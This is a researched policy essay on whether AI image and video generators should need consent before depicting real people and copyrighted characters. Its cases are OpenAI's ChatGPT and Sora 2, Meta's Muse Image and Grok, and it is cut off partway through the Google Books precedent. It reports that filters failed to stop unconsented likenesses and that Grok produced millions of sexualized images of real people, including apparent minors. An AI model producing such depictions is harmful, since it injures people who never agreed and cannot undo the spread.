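# Opt-in or opt-out: default rules for depicting real people and protected characters in generative AI

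## What a default decides, and for whom

Many AI image and video generators, which turn a written request and sometimes a photo into a picture or clip, can depict real people and copyrighted characters recognisably. The companies that run them need a rule about whom and what they will depict, and the hard part is deciding what to do when the person or rights holder has never expressed a view. A company can refuse to depict a person or character until someone agrees, or it can depict them until someone objects. In July 2026 Meta let users put any adult with a public Instagram account into generated images, then withdrew the feature three days later. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) treated the episode as part of a wider fight over which side has to act first.

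### One request under two rules

Suppose a user asks for a ten-second video of a named, living film star riding a tandem bicycle with SpongeBob SquarePants. Neither the actor nor Paramount, which owns the character, has ever told the company behind the generator what it may do.

Under an opt-in default, the system refuses to depict a person or character until that person, or the character's rights-holder, agrees. A rights-holder is whoever can legally permit or forbid a use, such as a studio, an author, or an estate acting for a dead person. Under an opt-out default, the system depicts the person or character until that person or the rights-holder objects. If a user requests a video of an actor who has neither agreed nor objected, an opt-in system refuses, while an opt-out system makes a video that the user can post within minutes. The actor may hear about the video from a friend, or may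 never hear about it.

If the actor agrees and Paramount doesn't answer, an opt-in default still blocks the video because it needs Paramount's permission too. If the actor objects and Paramount doesn't answer, an opt-out default also blocks it. Either party can stop the video under either default, but under opt-in they can do so by staying silent. Once both have answered, the two defaults give the same result. A default therefore matters only for people who haven't answered, and how much it matters depends on how many of them there are and why they are silent. Some don't mind, some don't know the product exists, and some gave up on the form.

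An objection usually comes after somebody has already made a depiction. When Meta's feature was live, opting out stopped new images but did not delete the old ones, according to TechSpot's *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you* (2026).

A company can also mix the rules, as OpenAI did when it launched its Sora 2 video model in September 2025 with an opt-in default for living people and an opt-out default for characters. Under those defaults, the tandem video is blocked because of the actor, but a video of SpongeBob cycling alone is allowed.

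### What "automatically opted in" means

Press coverage often describes opt-out defaults as "opt-in". TechSpot wrote that Meta's tool had "automatically opted" all public Instagram profiles in, and the law firm CMS called the same arrangement an "automatic opt-in". The default was in fact opt-out, since Meta allowed the depictions until the account holder changed a setting. The phrase has a certain logic, because the company has ticked the box on the user's behalf, but "opt-in" normally means that users have chosen to take part, and these users had not.

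Researchers also reverse the usual labels. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) uses "opt-in by default" for AI developers' habit of treating whatever is online as free to use. The paper, from Sony AI, argues instead for "opt-out by default", meaning that a system should not use anyone's work until the rights-holder gives permission, which is ordinarily called an opt-in default. Whatever the label, a default is opt-out if the generator will depict a person who has never heard of the product.

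### Training, generation and distribution

People who want to control what AI does with their face or their work can try to do so at several stages. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, trace copyright through what they call the generative-AI supply chain, from the original creative works through datasets and model training to the deployed service and what happens to its outputs. They note that most users directly see only the generation stage. Hutiri and colleagues group the stages into three points of control: training, inference (running a finished model, which here means generation) and dissemination.

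Consent to training lets a company use photos, films or drawings to build a model. It is close to all-or-nothing, because withdrawing a work does little once a model has learned from it. The developer can also train later models on synthetic data from the earlier one, after which nobody can trace the original owner. Control over distribution determines whether a user may post the finished clip or put it in an advertisement, and whether a host must remove it after a complaint. Under the rule known as notice-and-takedown, the host must remove it but need not check clips beforehand. The choice of default for depictions applies between these two stages, at generation, when the system either makes the picture or refuses.

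An answer at one stage does not settle the others. A model trained on every episode of a cartoon can still refuse to draw its characters, and a model that has never seen a particular person can depict them from a reference. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes the model observing a video of a team member and then placing that person in any scene, with an accurate appearance and voice. Public argument tends to blur these stages. CMS listed training on public posts among the concerns about Meta's tool, but the feature Meta withdrew let users point the generator at someone's account when making an image. The withdrawal notice in Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) does not mention training.

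### The legal ideas involved

A likeness is a recognisable rendering of a real person's face, body or voice. In many US states, a right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, image and voice. A claimant typically has to show that someone used their identity without consent for commercial advantage and that this caused harm (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining right of publicity*). Courts have interpreted "identity" to include an imitated voice. Other countries have personality rights, which protect a person's name and image. Because the American right concerns commercial use, it clearly covers an advertisement in which an AI-generated likeness of an actor praises a food supplement, but it may not cover a clip that one friend sends another as a joke.

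Copyright gives authors control over copying, distributing and adapting their original work for a limited period. It can protect a sufficiently distinctive character as well as the films the character appears in, so a new clip of SpongeBob can infringe even if it reproduces no existing frame. Copyright does not generally protect style. In 2025 many people asked for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, and Hutiri and colleagues note that the law does not usually treat such imitation as infringement. The law also allows some uses of protected material without permission, such as parody.

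Trademark law protects the names, logos and sometimes character images that buyers use to identify a product's source. Owners usually complain that the public will be misled about where something comes from or who sponsors it, so a generated cartoon sponge on a cereal box is a more obvious trademark problem than the same sponge in a private clip. A trademark can last as long as its owner keeps using it in trade.

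Works in the public domain have no copyright holder, mostly because their copyright has expired, and anyone may copy from them. The 1928 *Steamboat Willie* version of Mickey Mouse entered the US public domain in January 2024, but later versions remain in copyright and Disney keeps its trademarks. A guardrail is a filter that stops a model from returning certain images or videos, and one that rejects every prompt containing "Mickey Mouse" will block some requests that nobody has a legal right to stop.

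One clip can involve several of these rights. The tandem video uses the actor's likeness and Paramount's character, possibly the show's logo, and perhaps the voice of the performer who plays the sponge. Permission for one does not cover the rest.

### The people a default affects

Most living people are private individuals, and they are the least likely to have told an AI company what they want. A generator usually can't draw them from a name alone, so a depiction tends to start with a user uploading their photo or tagging their account. Axios reported that Meta did not notify people when someone made an image of them. Their silence is therefore very weak evidence of what they want.

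Public figures are easier to depict, since a model may know their faces from training, and they have organizations that look after their interests. Within days of Meta's launch, the talent agency CAA called for clear, documented consent, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA recommended that its members, and all Instagram users, opt out. Famous people have more to lose from a false endorsement, but the public also has a stronger claim to report on them and make fun of them. Deciding who counts as a public figure takes judgement, and some companies would rather not do it. Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company had set up an opt-out list for anyone its image model could depict because it did not want to decide who was "important enough".

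The dead can't agree or object to being depicted, though an estate may do so for them if there is one. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami's law review, observed that OpenAI still let Sora users depict celebrities if they were dead. After Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice complained about videos of her father, OpenAI paused depictions of him and said estates could ask it not to use a likeness (Fortune, 2025). Estates have a legal say for 20 years after death in Virginia and potentially forever in Tennessee. A strict opt-in default would in effect permanently ban depictions of historical figures who have no heirs or estate.

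Owners of famous characters can cope best with either rule, because they know the generators exist, they employ lawyers, and companies contact them. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* reported that after Disney opted out, users found they could not generate Spider-Man or Darth Vader, though many other characters remained available. Not all owners want to refuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Sora update #1* that many were excited by what he called "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to specify how their characters could appear, or to keep them out entirely. Permission is conditional when an owner agrees only to stated uses, users, channels or periods, and can withdraw.

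A web-comic artist has the same copyright protection as Disney but not the staff to enforce it. At Sora 2's launch, OpenAI accepted no blanket request covering everything an owner held, so owners had to block characters one at a time or flag particular videos, according to *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), published by a Harvard law journal. Other works have too many owners, or none that anyone can find. A single music track can involve several singers, a songwriter, a producer and the owner of a sample, as Hutiri and colleagues point out. Rights also lapse or change hands through sale or death, and many folk songs have no traceable author. The two defaults differ most in these cases. If nobody can trace the owner of an old comic-strip character, an opt-in default keeps the character out of reach until the copyright expires and an opt-out default leaves it open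 to everyone, in both cases without a decision by anyone entitled to make one.

Users and audiences also have a stake, but neither default gives them a say. Users lose satire, fan art and family jokes when a system refuses, and Jang argued that companies undercount this loss because nobody sees what people never got to make. Audiences can benefit from videos of real people and protected characters, but can also be fooled by them. The subject's consent does little to prevent that, because an actor may license a fake scene that viewers take for a real one. Visible labels are meant to prevent this confusion, and a company can attach them under either default.

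### How a company carries out each default

To run an opt-out default, a company keeps a blocklist. When someone objects, the company checks that the objection comes from the person or the owner, then adds the name to the list. The system then has to detect requests that involve a listed subject. OpenAI describes several layers of checking in ChatGPT Images 2.0: classifiers read the written request before generation starts, others inspect any image the user supplies, and a last step analyses the finished picture before the user sees it. A blocklist can work at each layer. The text check catches "SpongeBob" but may well miss "a square yellow sponge in brown shorts", in which case the company depends on recognising the character in the output. Real people are harder to block in one respect, because the company needs some record of an objector's face to spot it in an uploaded photo. A person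 who wants no part in the system may therefore have to give it a picture first.

An opt-in default needs a list of permitted subjects and a way to verify the identity of whoever gives permission. Sora, the app that OpenAI built around Sora 2 and closed in April 2026, had both for living people. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes safeguards that, at launch, blocked videos of real people other than users who had consented through a feature first called cameo and later characters. To join, a user made a short video-and-audio recording in the app, which both verified their identity and captured their likeness. They then chose who could use their likeness, and could revoke access or remove any video that included them. People who never made a recording were meant to be excluded without having to do anything.

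The list of permitted subjects works only if the system also recognises that a request involves a real person or a protected character. For people, a company can apply a blunt rule and restrict any upload containing a photorealistic person, as OpenAI did at first. No similar rule works for characters, because a cartoon sponge that a user invented is the same kind of picture as one that a studio owns. The company therefore needs some catalogue of who owns which characters.

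Hutiri and colleagues propose building a consent registry. One software agent picks out the people and works named in a request, and a second looks them up. If a named person or work has no entry, the system won't use it. In their example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Grimes's entry lets people combine her voice with their own original recordings, but not with somebody else's song. "Rolling in the Deep" has no entry. Either fact would block the request, and the system would steer the user towards a version that Grimes permits. The team concedes that nobody has yet established how accurately software can make these checks, and that the scheme needs the industry to take part.

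A much less strict arrangement relies on the user to confirm consent. By March 2026, Sora users could make videos from photos of family and friends after attesting that the people in them consented, as OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains. This is formally still an opt-in default, but the company hears of the permission only from the person who wants the video. OpenAI put stricter filters on these videos than on those made with its own consent feature, and even stricter ones on photos of children.

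## The defaults OpenAI and Meta tried in 2025 and 2026

Between March 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI and Meta launched three products that would depict certain people or characters without prior permission from those people or the characters' owners. The first product relaxed an existing rule.

### ChatGPT's opt-out list for public figures

Until early 2025, ChatGPT made pictures with OpenAI's DALL·E models, which had filters meant to stop them from drawing any public figure. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI introduced a new generator built into GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a tool that could produce photorealistic pictures, transform uploaded images and follow detailed instructions. The tool could also draw many famous people from a text prompt alone.

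The developer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's new rule on launch day in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. OpenAI would no longer block pictures of adult public figures, hoping to make room for educational, historical, satirical and political images. Public figures could opt out. OpenAI would still try to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and anything that broke its policies on violence, hateful imagery or erotic content.

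So on Monday ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to depict a senator, and on Tuesday it was allowed to, until someone in the senator's office learned about the opt-out list and used it. But OpenAI released the new generator gradually, and for a while some users still got DALL·E pictures with no on-screen notice. If a prompt about a politician failed, a user couldn't tell whether the politician had opted out or ChatGPT had passed the request to the older model. OpenAI later added a note to DALL·E images.

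OpenAI's rule let public figures join the opt-out list, though Jang described it as open to anyone the model could depict. The difference matters little to private individuals, who mostly appear when somebody uploads a photo. Uploads worked well, and when Willison gave ChatGPT a selfie and asked for a bear beside him, the picture clearly showed him, though with a garbled T-shirt and an extra earphone. If a friend had uploaded the selfie instead, Willison would have had to rely on the general rules against harmful edits.

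Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out. It is hard to know whether they did, because there seems to be no public count of the people on the opt-out list. It is also unclear whether OpenAI still runs the list. People on it can't easily check that it works, except by asking ChatGPT for pictures of themselves. Users make these images in private conversations, so someone who opted out may never see the ones ChatGPT makes anyway.

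### Sora 2 and its three rules

Six months later, OpenAI put three different rules into a single product. It launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an iPhone app that was invitation-only at first. Users made short videos with sound in the app and scrolled through other people's.

For living people, Sora used an opt-in default based on cameo recordings. OpenAI also said at launch that Sora would not make videos of public figures from text or accept existing video as a starting point. Even with consent, OpenAI ran extra checks for nudity, graphic violence and likely fraud on videos showing real people, and it set stricter limits on how others could use a teenager's likeness.

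Users could generate videos of characters unless the rights holders opted out, and rights holders could not opt out all their characters at once. A studio with several hundred characters that first heard of the rule when the app launched could either rush to list them or wait for videos to appear and flag them.

The dead had the least protection. Users could depict them freely, and could show Martin Luther King Jr. doing almost anything. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's published safeguards, which ruled out text-to-video generation of public figures and made no exception for the dead.

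In Sora 2's first days, people made videos of SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform, Pikachus on a grill and Sam Altman shoplifting, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*. The likeness rule allowed the shoplifting video because Altman had recorded himself and let other users depict him. Even under an opt-in default, someone who gives broad permission can appear in videos they would not have chosen.

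### Altman's reversal on characters

On 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI gave up its opt-out default for characters. Altman announced that rights-holders would get "more granular control", similar to the opt-in rule for living people but with extra settings. He credited feedback from users and rights-holders, and said OpenAI had discussed the question at length before launch. The original default was therefore a deliberate choice.

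Altman did not explicitly say what would happen to a character whose owner did nothing, but his comparison with the likeness rule implies that Sora would refuse to generate it. By the app's eighth day, 404 Media reported, users were struggling to generate anything without a violation error, and the blocked prompts included public-domain characters. Altman had warned of the opposite mistake, that Sora would let through some videos it should block.

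In the same post, he also proposed sharing some revenue with rights-holders who wanted users to generate their characters. People were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, many for tiny audiences, and the company needed to earn money from the videos. The first change supported this plan, since an owner has little to license if users can already generate the character for free. Disney later agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, but the deal ended when OpenAI closed the app.

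Altman also said OpenAI would experiment in Sora and then apply the results consistently across its products. At the time, its rules for public figures differed between Sora and ChatGPT. In October 2025, Sora would not put a living senator in a video unless the senator had opted in, but the ChatGPT image rule announced in March let users generate images of the senator unless the senator had opted out.

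### Bryan Cranston and the living

OpenAI kept its opt-in rule for living people, but its filters didn't always enforce it. During the invitation-only launch, users made videos with the face and voice of the *Breaking Bad* actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and several talent organizations issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations. The company said it had strengthened its guardrails against copying the voice and likeness of people who had not opted in, and it promised to respond quickly to complaints.

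OpenAI's published tests had no category for ordinary scenes with a person who had never agreed to appear, so a video of Cranston chatting amiably on a sofa would not have counted as a failure. Before launch, the company ran thousands of adversarial prompts through its filters and measured how much unsafe material they caught and how much harmless material they let pass. For sexual content that used someone's likeness, the filters caught 98.4% of the unsafe videos. The other categories were sexual content without a likeness, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism.

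Actors are also hard to fit into a system with one rule for faces and another for characters. If neither Cranston nor the owner of *Breaking Bad* had done anything, the launch rules would have allowed depictions of the show's hero, Walter White, but not of Cranston, whose face the character has. The system needed some way to decide which rule applied. The joint statement did not explain how users had got past the filters, so it is unclear whether this overlap played any part.

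The complaint reached OpenAI through a well-known actor backed by a union and an agency. A private person whose likeness got past the same filters could have used the in-app reporting button, but only if they knew about the video.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and the dead

Families of dead celebrities began to complain within a week of the launch. Zelda Williams, daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, and Bernice King said the same about hers, Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI first told reporters that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to keep those figures' likenesses out of Sora. That phrase does not clearly cover King, who was killed in 1968. On 16 October, in a joint statement with King's estate, OpenAI acknowledged that some users had made disrespectful depictions of him, and announced the pause on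 his likeness and the wider right of estates to object.

The pause applied to only one man. For everyone else who had died, OpenAI replaced free depiction with an opt-out default, whereas for characters it moved towards requiring permission first. It defended the opt-out default on the grounds that depicting historical figures involves strong free-speech interests, although it thought families should ultimately have a say.

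### Sora's decline and closure

Sora went to the top of Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads within five days, faster than ChatGPT had. OpenAI then restricted the use of protected characters, and six months after launch the app was finished. Users may have come for characters like SpongeBob and left when they could no longer use them, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The download figures do not fit that story well, and they are inconsistent. Broderick and Bumas's *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since* and Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* both use data from the analytics firm Appfigures but report different figures for December.

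| Period | Downloads, Neowin | Downloads, Broderick and Bumas |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September to end of October 2025 | 3.0 million | nearly 2.7 million (iPhone only) |
| November 2025 | 3.2 million | 3.3 million |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | 3.2 million |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | no figure |

Downloads rose in November in both series, a month after Altman's announcement. The rise came from the Android version, which OpenAI released on 4 November, since iPhone downloads were already falling. The invitation requirement had also held down the early numbers. In December, downloads were almost level in one series and about a third lower in the other. The larger fall would be a bad sign because app downloads normally grow that month, as Dataconomy noted, when people unwrap new phones.

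The timing of Sora's most popular videos fits the change of rule. OpenAI didn't publish viewing figures for Sora, so Broderick and Bumas followed accounts that reposted its videos on Instagram and YouTube. Nearly all the biggest successes came in the first week or two, when characters were easiest to get. But Sora was also new then and widely covered in the press, so the repost numbers can't separate the effect of the rule change from the effect of novelty. Broderick and Bumas attribute the decline to boredom, which they see as the usual course for AI products of this kind.

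OpenAI could have isolated the effect of its new character rule by keeping the old rule for some users and comparing how long each group stayed. No such comparison has become public. Within three weeks, OpenAI had also tightened its likeness filters, paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. and created a procedure for estates, so even a sharp drop in use in October could have had several causes.

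OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites a Wall Street Journal account in which the app grew to about a million users and then fell to around half that, while competition from Anthropic pushed OpenAI to move its computing power to coding and business products. The Verge, in reporting reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, noted that OpenAI had published advice on using Sora safely the day before the announcement. The Verge's industry sources thought Sora lagged behind rival video models.

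Disputes over rights were part of the background. The Journal's account lists copyright problems among Sora's difficulties, along with worries inside the company that low-quality clips made to attract clicks were damaging its brand. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) also describes the alarm the app had caused in Hollywood. But a product that costs about a million dollars a day and loses half its users is in trouble under either default, so the closure doesn't show that either asking permission or initially failing to ask ruined the app.

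### Meta's Muse Image

On Tuesday 7 July 2026, Meta released Muse Image, the first image generator from its Superintelligence Labs division. At launch, users could bring real people into a picture by typing the @-name of a public Instagram account into a prompt, and Meta AI would draw on that account's photos. Meta originally suggested using the feature for event invitations, mock-ups of joint creative projects and personalized graphics, according to the text preserved in Thurrott's *Meta's New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos*.

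The feature removed an obstacle that had mostly protected private individuals, since a username now did the work of an uploaded photo.

Meta automatically excluded private accounts and accounts belonging to anyone under 18. Adults with public accounts had to opt out by turning off two switches under "Sharing and reuse" in Instagram's settings, one for posts and one for reels (short videos). Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026) found both switches on by default and noted that the posts switch also covered the profile photo. Meta labelled the switches as governing reuse "on Instagram and with AI features at Meta", so a creator who was happy for fans to remix her reels but didn't want them putting her face into generated pictures had no obvious way to allow one without the other.

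The protection applied to accounts rather than to the people depicted. Ticong (2026), in *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*, pointed out that Meta hadn't explained what would happen to a child who appears in an adult's public post. The same question arises for an adult who has a private account, or no account, but appears in a friend's public holiday photos. Only the friend could turn the setting off, even though the other person was the one at risk.

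An opt-out default depends on people finding out in time to object. Instagram already notified users when a public account reused their content in a remix, a sticker or a template, but Meta stated on its support page that they would get no notice about content others made from their photos with its AI features.

Some people who did find out could not yet opt out. MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* warned readers that Meta was still rolling out the opt-out control along with the feature, and told anyone who couldn't see it to check again in a day or two. It is unclear whether other users could tag an account during that gap. Making the account private did not remove existing pictures.

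The actor Hannah Einbinder and several privacy groups joined CAA and SAG-AFTRA in objecting, and the union rejected anything short of a clear opt-in. Meta at first defended the design by pointing to its easy controls and its protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. In an Axios story published on Friday 10 July, Alexandr Wang, head of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, said the company was still being "thoughtful" about the next steps. At 3:45 p.m. Pacific time that day, Meta announced that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. The union welcomed the decision as "the responsible thing to do" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*).

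Meta withdrew the tagging but kept the generator. Users could no longer use a person's name to get a picture of their face, but they could still start from an existing photo and blend several pictures into one, so someone may still have been able to save a public photo and upload it. In its notice, Meta did not mention the pictures users had made in the three days when tagging worked.

### Complaints, reversals and missing numbers

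Altman attributed OpenAI's reversal to feedback from rights-holders and users, and Meta also cited feedback. OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. Lawsuits or the fear of them may also have mattered, but neither company gave that as a reason. These cases suggest that organized complaints can change a default within days.

An opt-out default may still last. ChatGPT's rule for public figures, the oldest of the three, met no comparable revolt. It was also the least visible, because the pictures appeared in private conversations rather than a public feed, and it affected people who were used to seeing themselves in cartoons and parodies. Muse Image affected ordinary people, worked from a username, and didn't notify the people it depicted. Any of these differences could have caused the anger even if Meta had chosen another default, and the missing notification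 would have been fairly easy to fix.

The complaints are also a poor guide to what most people wanted. They came from a union, agencies, advocacy groups, famous families and a few well-known actors, who may well have spoken for many others but did not count how many. There is no known count of the Instagram users who turned the switches off. Even if Meta released one, it would cover three days when some account holders hadn't yet received the switches and many had probably not heard of the feature.

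Meta never tried the opt-in rule its critics asked for, which would have kept the tagging but left the switches off until account holders turned them on. That would have shown how many people were willing to let strangers use their faces. OpenAI ran an opt-in feature of this kind in Sora for about six months. Altman opted in, as the videos of him shoplifting show, but there seems to be no published count of how many others did, or how many later changed their minds.

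## The case for asking permission first

The groups that objected to Sora 2 and Muse Image wanted more than an easier opt-out form. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, and executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told members in an October 2025 memo, "Opt-out isn't consent — let alone informed consent." But they gave OpenAI credit for Sora's opt-in cameo feature, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2’s ‘Opt-Out’ Copyright Model*.

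Supporters of opt-in want to protect different things. SAG-AFTRA and the talent agencies mostly want control over faces, voices and performances. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big Hollywood studios, and a group of Japanese publishers want control over films and characters. Privacy groups want to protect people who post holiday photos. These groups borrow each other's arguments, but an argument that works for a real person's face may not work for a fictional character.

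### A right over one's own face

People's faces and voices are part of who they are, so they should decide who may imitate them. Someone who has never heard of a generator can't have made that decision, and a company that depicts them anyway makes it for them, even if the picture is flattering and does no harm.

After Sora users copied him, Bryan Cranston asked AI companies to respect performers' "personal and professional right" to manage replicas of themselves, in a joint statement reposted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections*. Responding to Sora 2, CAA called control, permission and payment "a fundamental right" of creative workers (quoted in No Film School's *Hollywood Fights Back Against Sora 2*).

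Taken literally, this argument would also rule out newspaper photos that politicians hate and cartoons that exaggerate their noses. Supporters can narrow it by pointing out that realistic generators show people apparently saying or doing things they never said or did. The narrower argument applies much better to a fake interview than to a caricature. It doesn't apply to characters at all, since SpongeBob has no self to protect and Paramount's claim is about property. CAA didn't separate the personal and property claims when it told Axios and others that nobody should use a person's "name, image, likeness, voice, or creative work" without documented consent.

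### Who should pay for the asking

One argument for asking permission first is that whoever creates a risk for profit should pay to prevent it. OpenAI chose to launch Sora 2, hoped to earn money from it and could decide what it would refuse to make, while Paramount merely owned SpongeBob. On that principle, OpenAI should have asked Paramount before letting users generate him. Within a week of the launch, Charles Rivkin, chief executive of the Motion Picture Association, said in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that preventing infringement on Sora 2 was OpenAI's responsibility and "not rightsholders'".

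On 31 October 2025, 17 Japanese companies, most of them manga publishers, joined Japan's animation and cartoonists' associations in a joint statement, Akita Shoten's *生成AI時代の創作と権利のあり方に関する共同声明* (2025). It called for AI companies to apply to owners for permission, instead of owners applying to AI companies for an opt-out. It also called for AI companies to disclose which works a model had trained on and to pay owners fairly when they agreed. Sam Altman's reversal on characters had not reassured the signatories, because he had only hinted at it personally online and they could not confirm that it was company policy. The same day, Shueisha's *生成ＡＩを利用した権利侵害への対応について* (2025) asked AI companies for protection beyond an opt-out and for remedies for owners.

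CODA, a trade body that fights piracy of Japanese films, anime and manga abroad, had written to OpenAI four days earlier. CODA (2025) argued that Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand and has no system that lets a company escape liability by dealing with objections later. CODA's *Statement on the Current State of Copyright Infringement by Generative AI Services*, from May 2026, reported that some services named a particular copyrighted work when users asked what was in a generated picture. CODA reasoned that a company whose system can make that connection can also filter the picture out. It did not say how often this happened, though, and naming a famous work is probably easier than recognizing an obscure one.

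The argument about cost shows why owners shouldn't bear it, but the company won't necessarily bear it either. An opt-in default doesn't require a company to ask anybody. The company can refuse every request for a clip and wait for owners to get in touch, leaving users without one. Sora's cameo feature worked roughly this way, since OpenAI waited for people to record themselves.

### Harm that a later objection can't undo

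A generated video can reach thousands of people before its subject hears of it, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. If a harm cannot be reversed, the check has to come before it happens. Ticong gives the example of a fabricated picture that suggests an endorsement, which others may repost without the depicted person ever seeing the original. Crabtree-Ireland told NPR that owners of films and characters could not feasibly find every use of their material (WBHM's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*). Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, complained to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was willing to "release something and apologize afterwards".

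How much asking permission first matters depends on the harm. A studio can often recover money for an unauthorized cartoon, but someone whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of them has no comparable remedy. In early 2026, that happened to a very large number of people.

### Grok and ordinary people's photos

From late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X got Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photos or put them in sexual poses. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how they used ordinary pictures that people had posted online.

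The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualized images of women, at least 41% of its image posts. Grok posted them in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, got a higher figure by also counting images of men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 as sexualized, which scales up to about three million.

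The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of people who looked like children, which gives the widely repeated estimate of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone would allow roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the estimate as a minimum and describes all of the images as child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the data support. CCDH didn't look at the prompts or the original photos, or determine whether anyone had consented (Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*), so some of the three million images may show people who asked for them. But even if only one in ten of the Times's 1.8 million showed a real woman who had not agreed, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.

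AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered more than 20,000 Grok images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or under. AI Forensics staff reviewed those by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing. Some targets could not object. Indicator reported that Grok had edited an image of the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, to put her in a bikini.

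Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X announced tighter limits within days, under which Grok's X account would no longer alter photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters later found Grok still producing sexualized images even when users stated that the subject had not consented. By mid-October, Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)).

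This is the best evidence that generators hurt ordinary people, and that the damage can happen before a complaint could stop it. But it is weak evidence for opt-in, because most supporters of opt-out want to ban these pictures too. OpenAI and Meta both kept limits on sexual pictures under their opt-out defaults. Such a ban applies whether or not the person has consented or objected. An opt-in rule also wouldn't have helped if xAI had not enforced it, and Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

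The two sides disagree about pictures that are unwelcome but not sexual, such as a teacher placed at a political rally or a shop owner apparently recommending a diet pill. The Grok counts don't include pictures like these.

### The people least able to keep watch

An opt-out protects people who know the product exists, find the setting and check later that it worked. Cranston had a union and agents to do some of this, but a teenager's aunt with a public Instagram account has neither. If protection should not depend on having such help, the company should exclude people until they opt in.

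Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, applied this to Muse Image, arguing that the setting "should absolutely be opt-in" because people who posted photos years ago could not have expected an image generator to use them. Privacy International told the BBC that AI companies treat people's pictures as "raw material to be exploited", according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026). Few people use most opt-outs, and supporters of opt-in say this is because people don't know about them or find them inconvenient, not because they are content.

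Even large owners may get unequal protection. In its 2026 statement, CODA said that generators seemed less likely to reproduce well-known American works than Japanese ones, and suspected that companies had taken steps to protect the American ones. If that is right, fame alone did not protect a work, and being close to the company's lawyers helped. CODA described the difference as a tendency and published no test results.

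Under opt-in, people still have to watch for depictions they haven't approved, because filters fail, as Cranston found. But they only have to catch the company's mistakes, while under opt-out they also have to catch everything the company allows.

### The Google Books ruling

The closest legal precedent concerns books. Google began scanning library collections in 2004 without asking the copyright owners, and in 2005 the Authors Guild and several publishers sued. The parties later negotiated a settlement that would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless the owners objected. Because the case was a class action, the settlement would have bound every owner in the class who didn't formally leave, including those who had never heard of it. A judge therefore had to decide whether it was fair to them.

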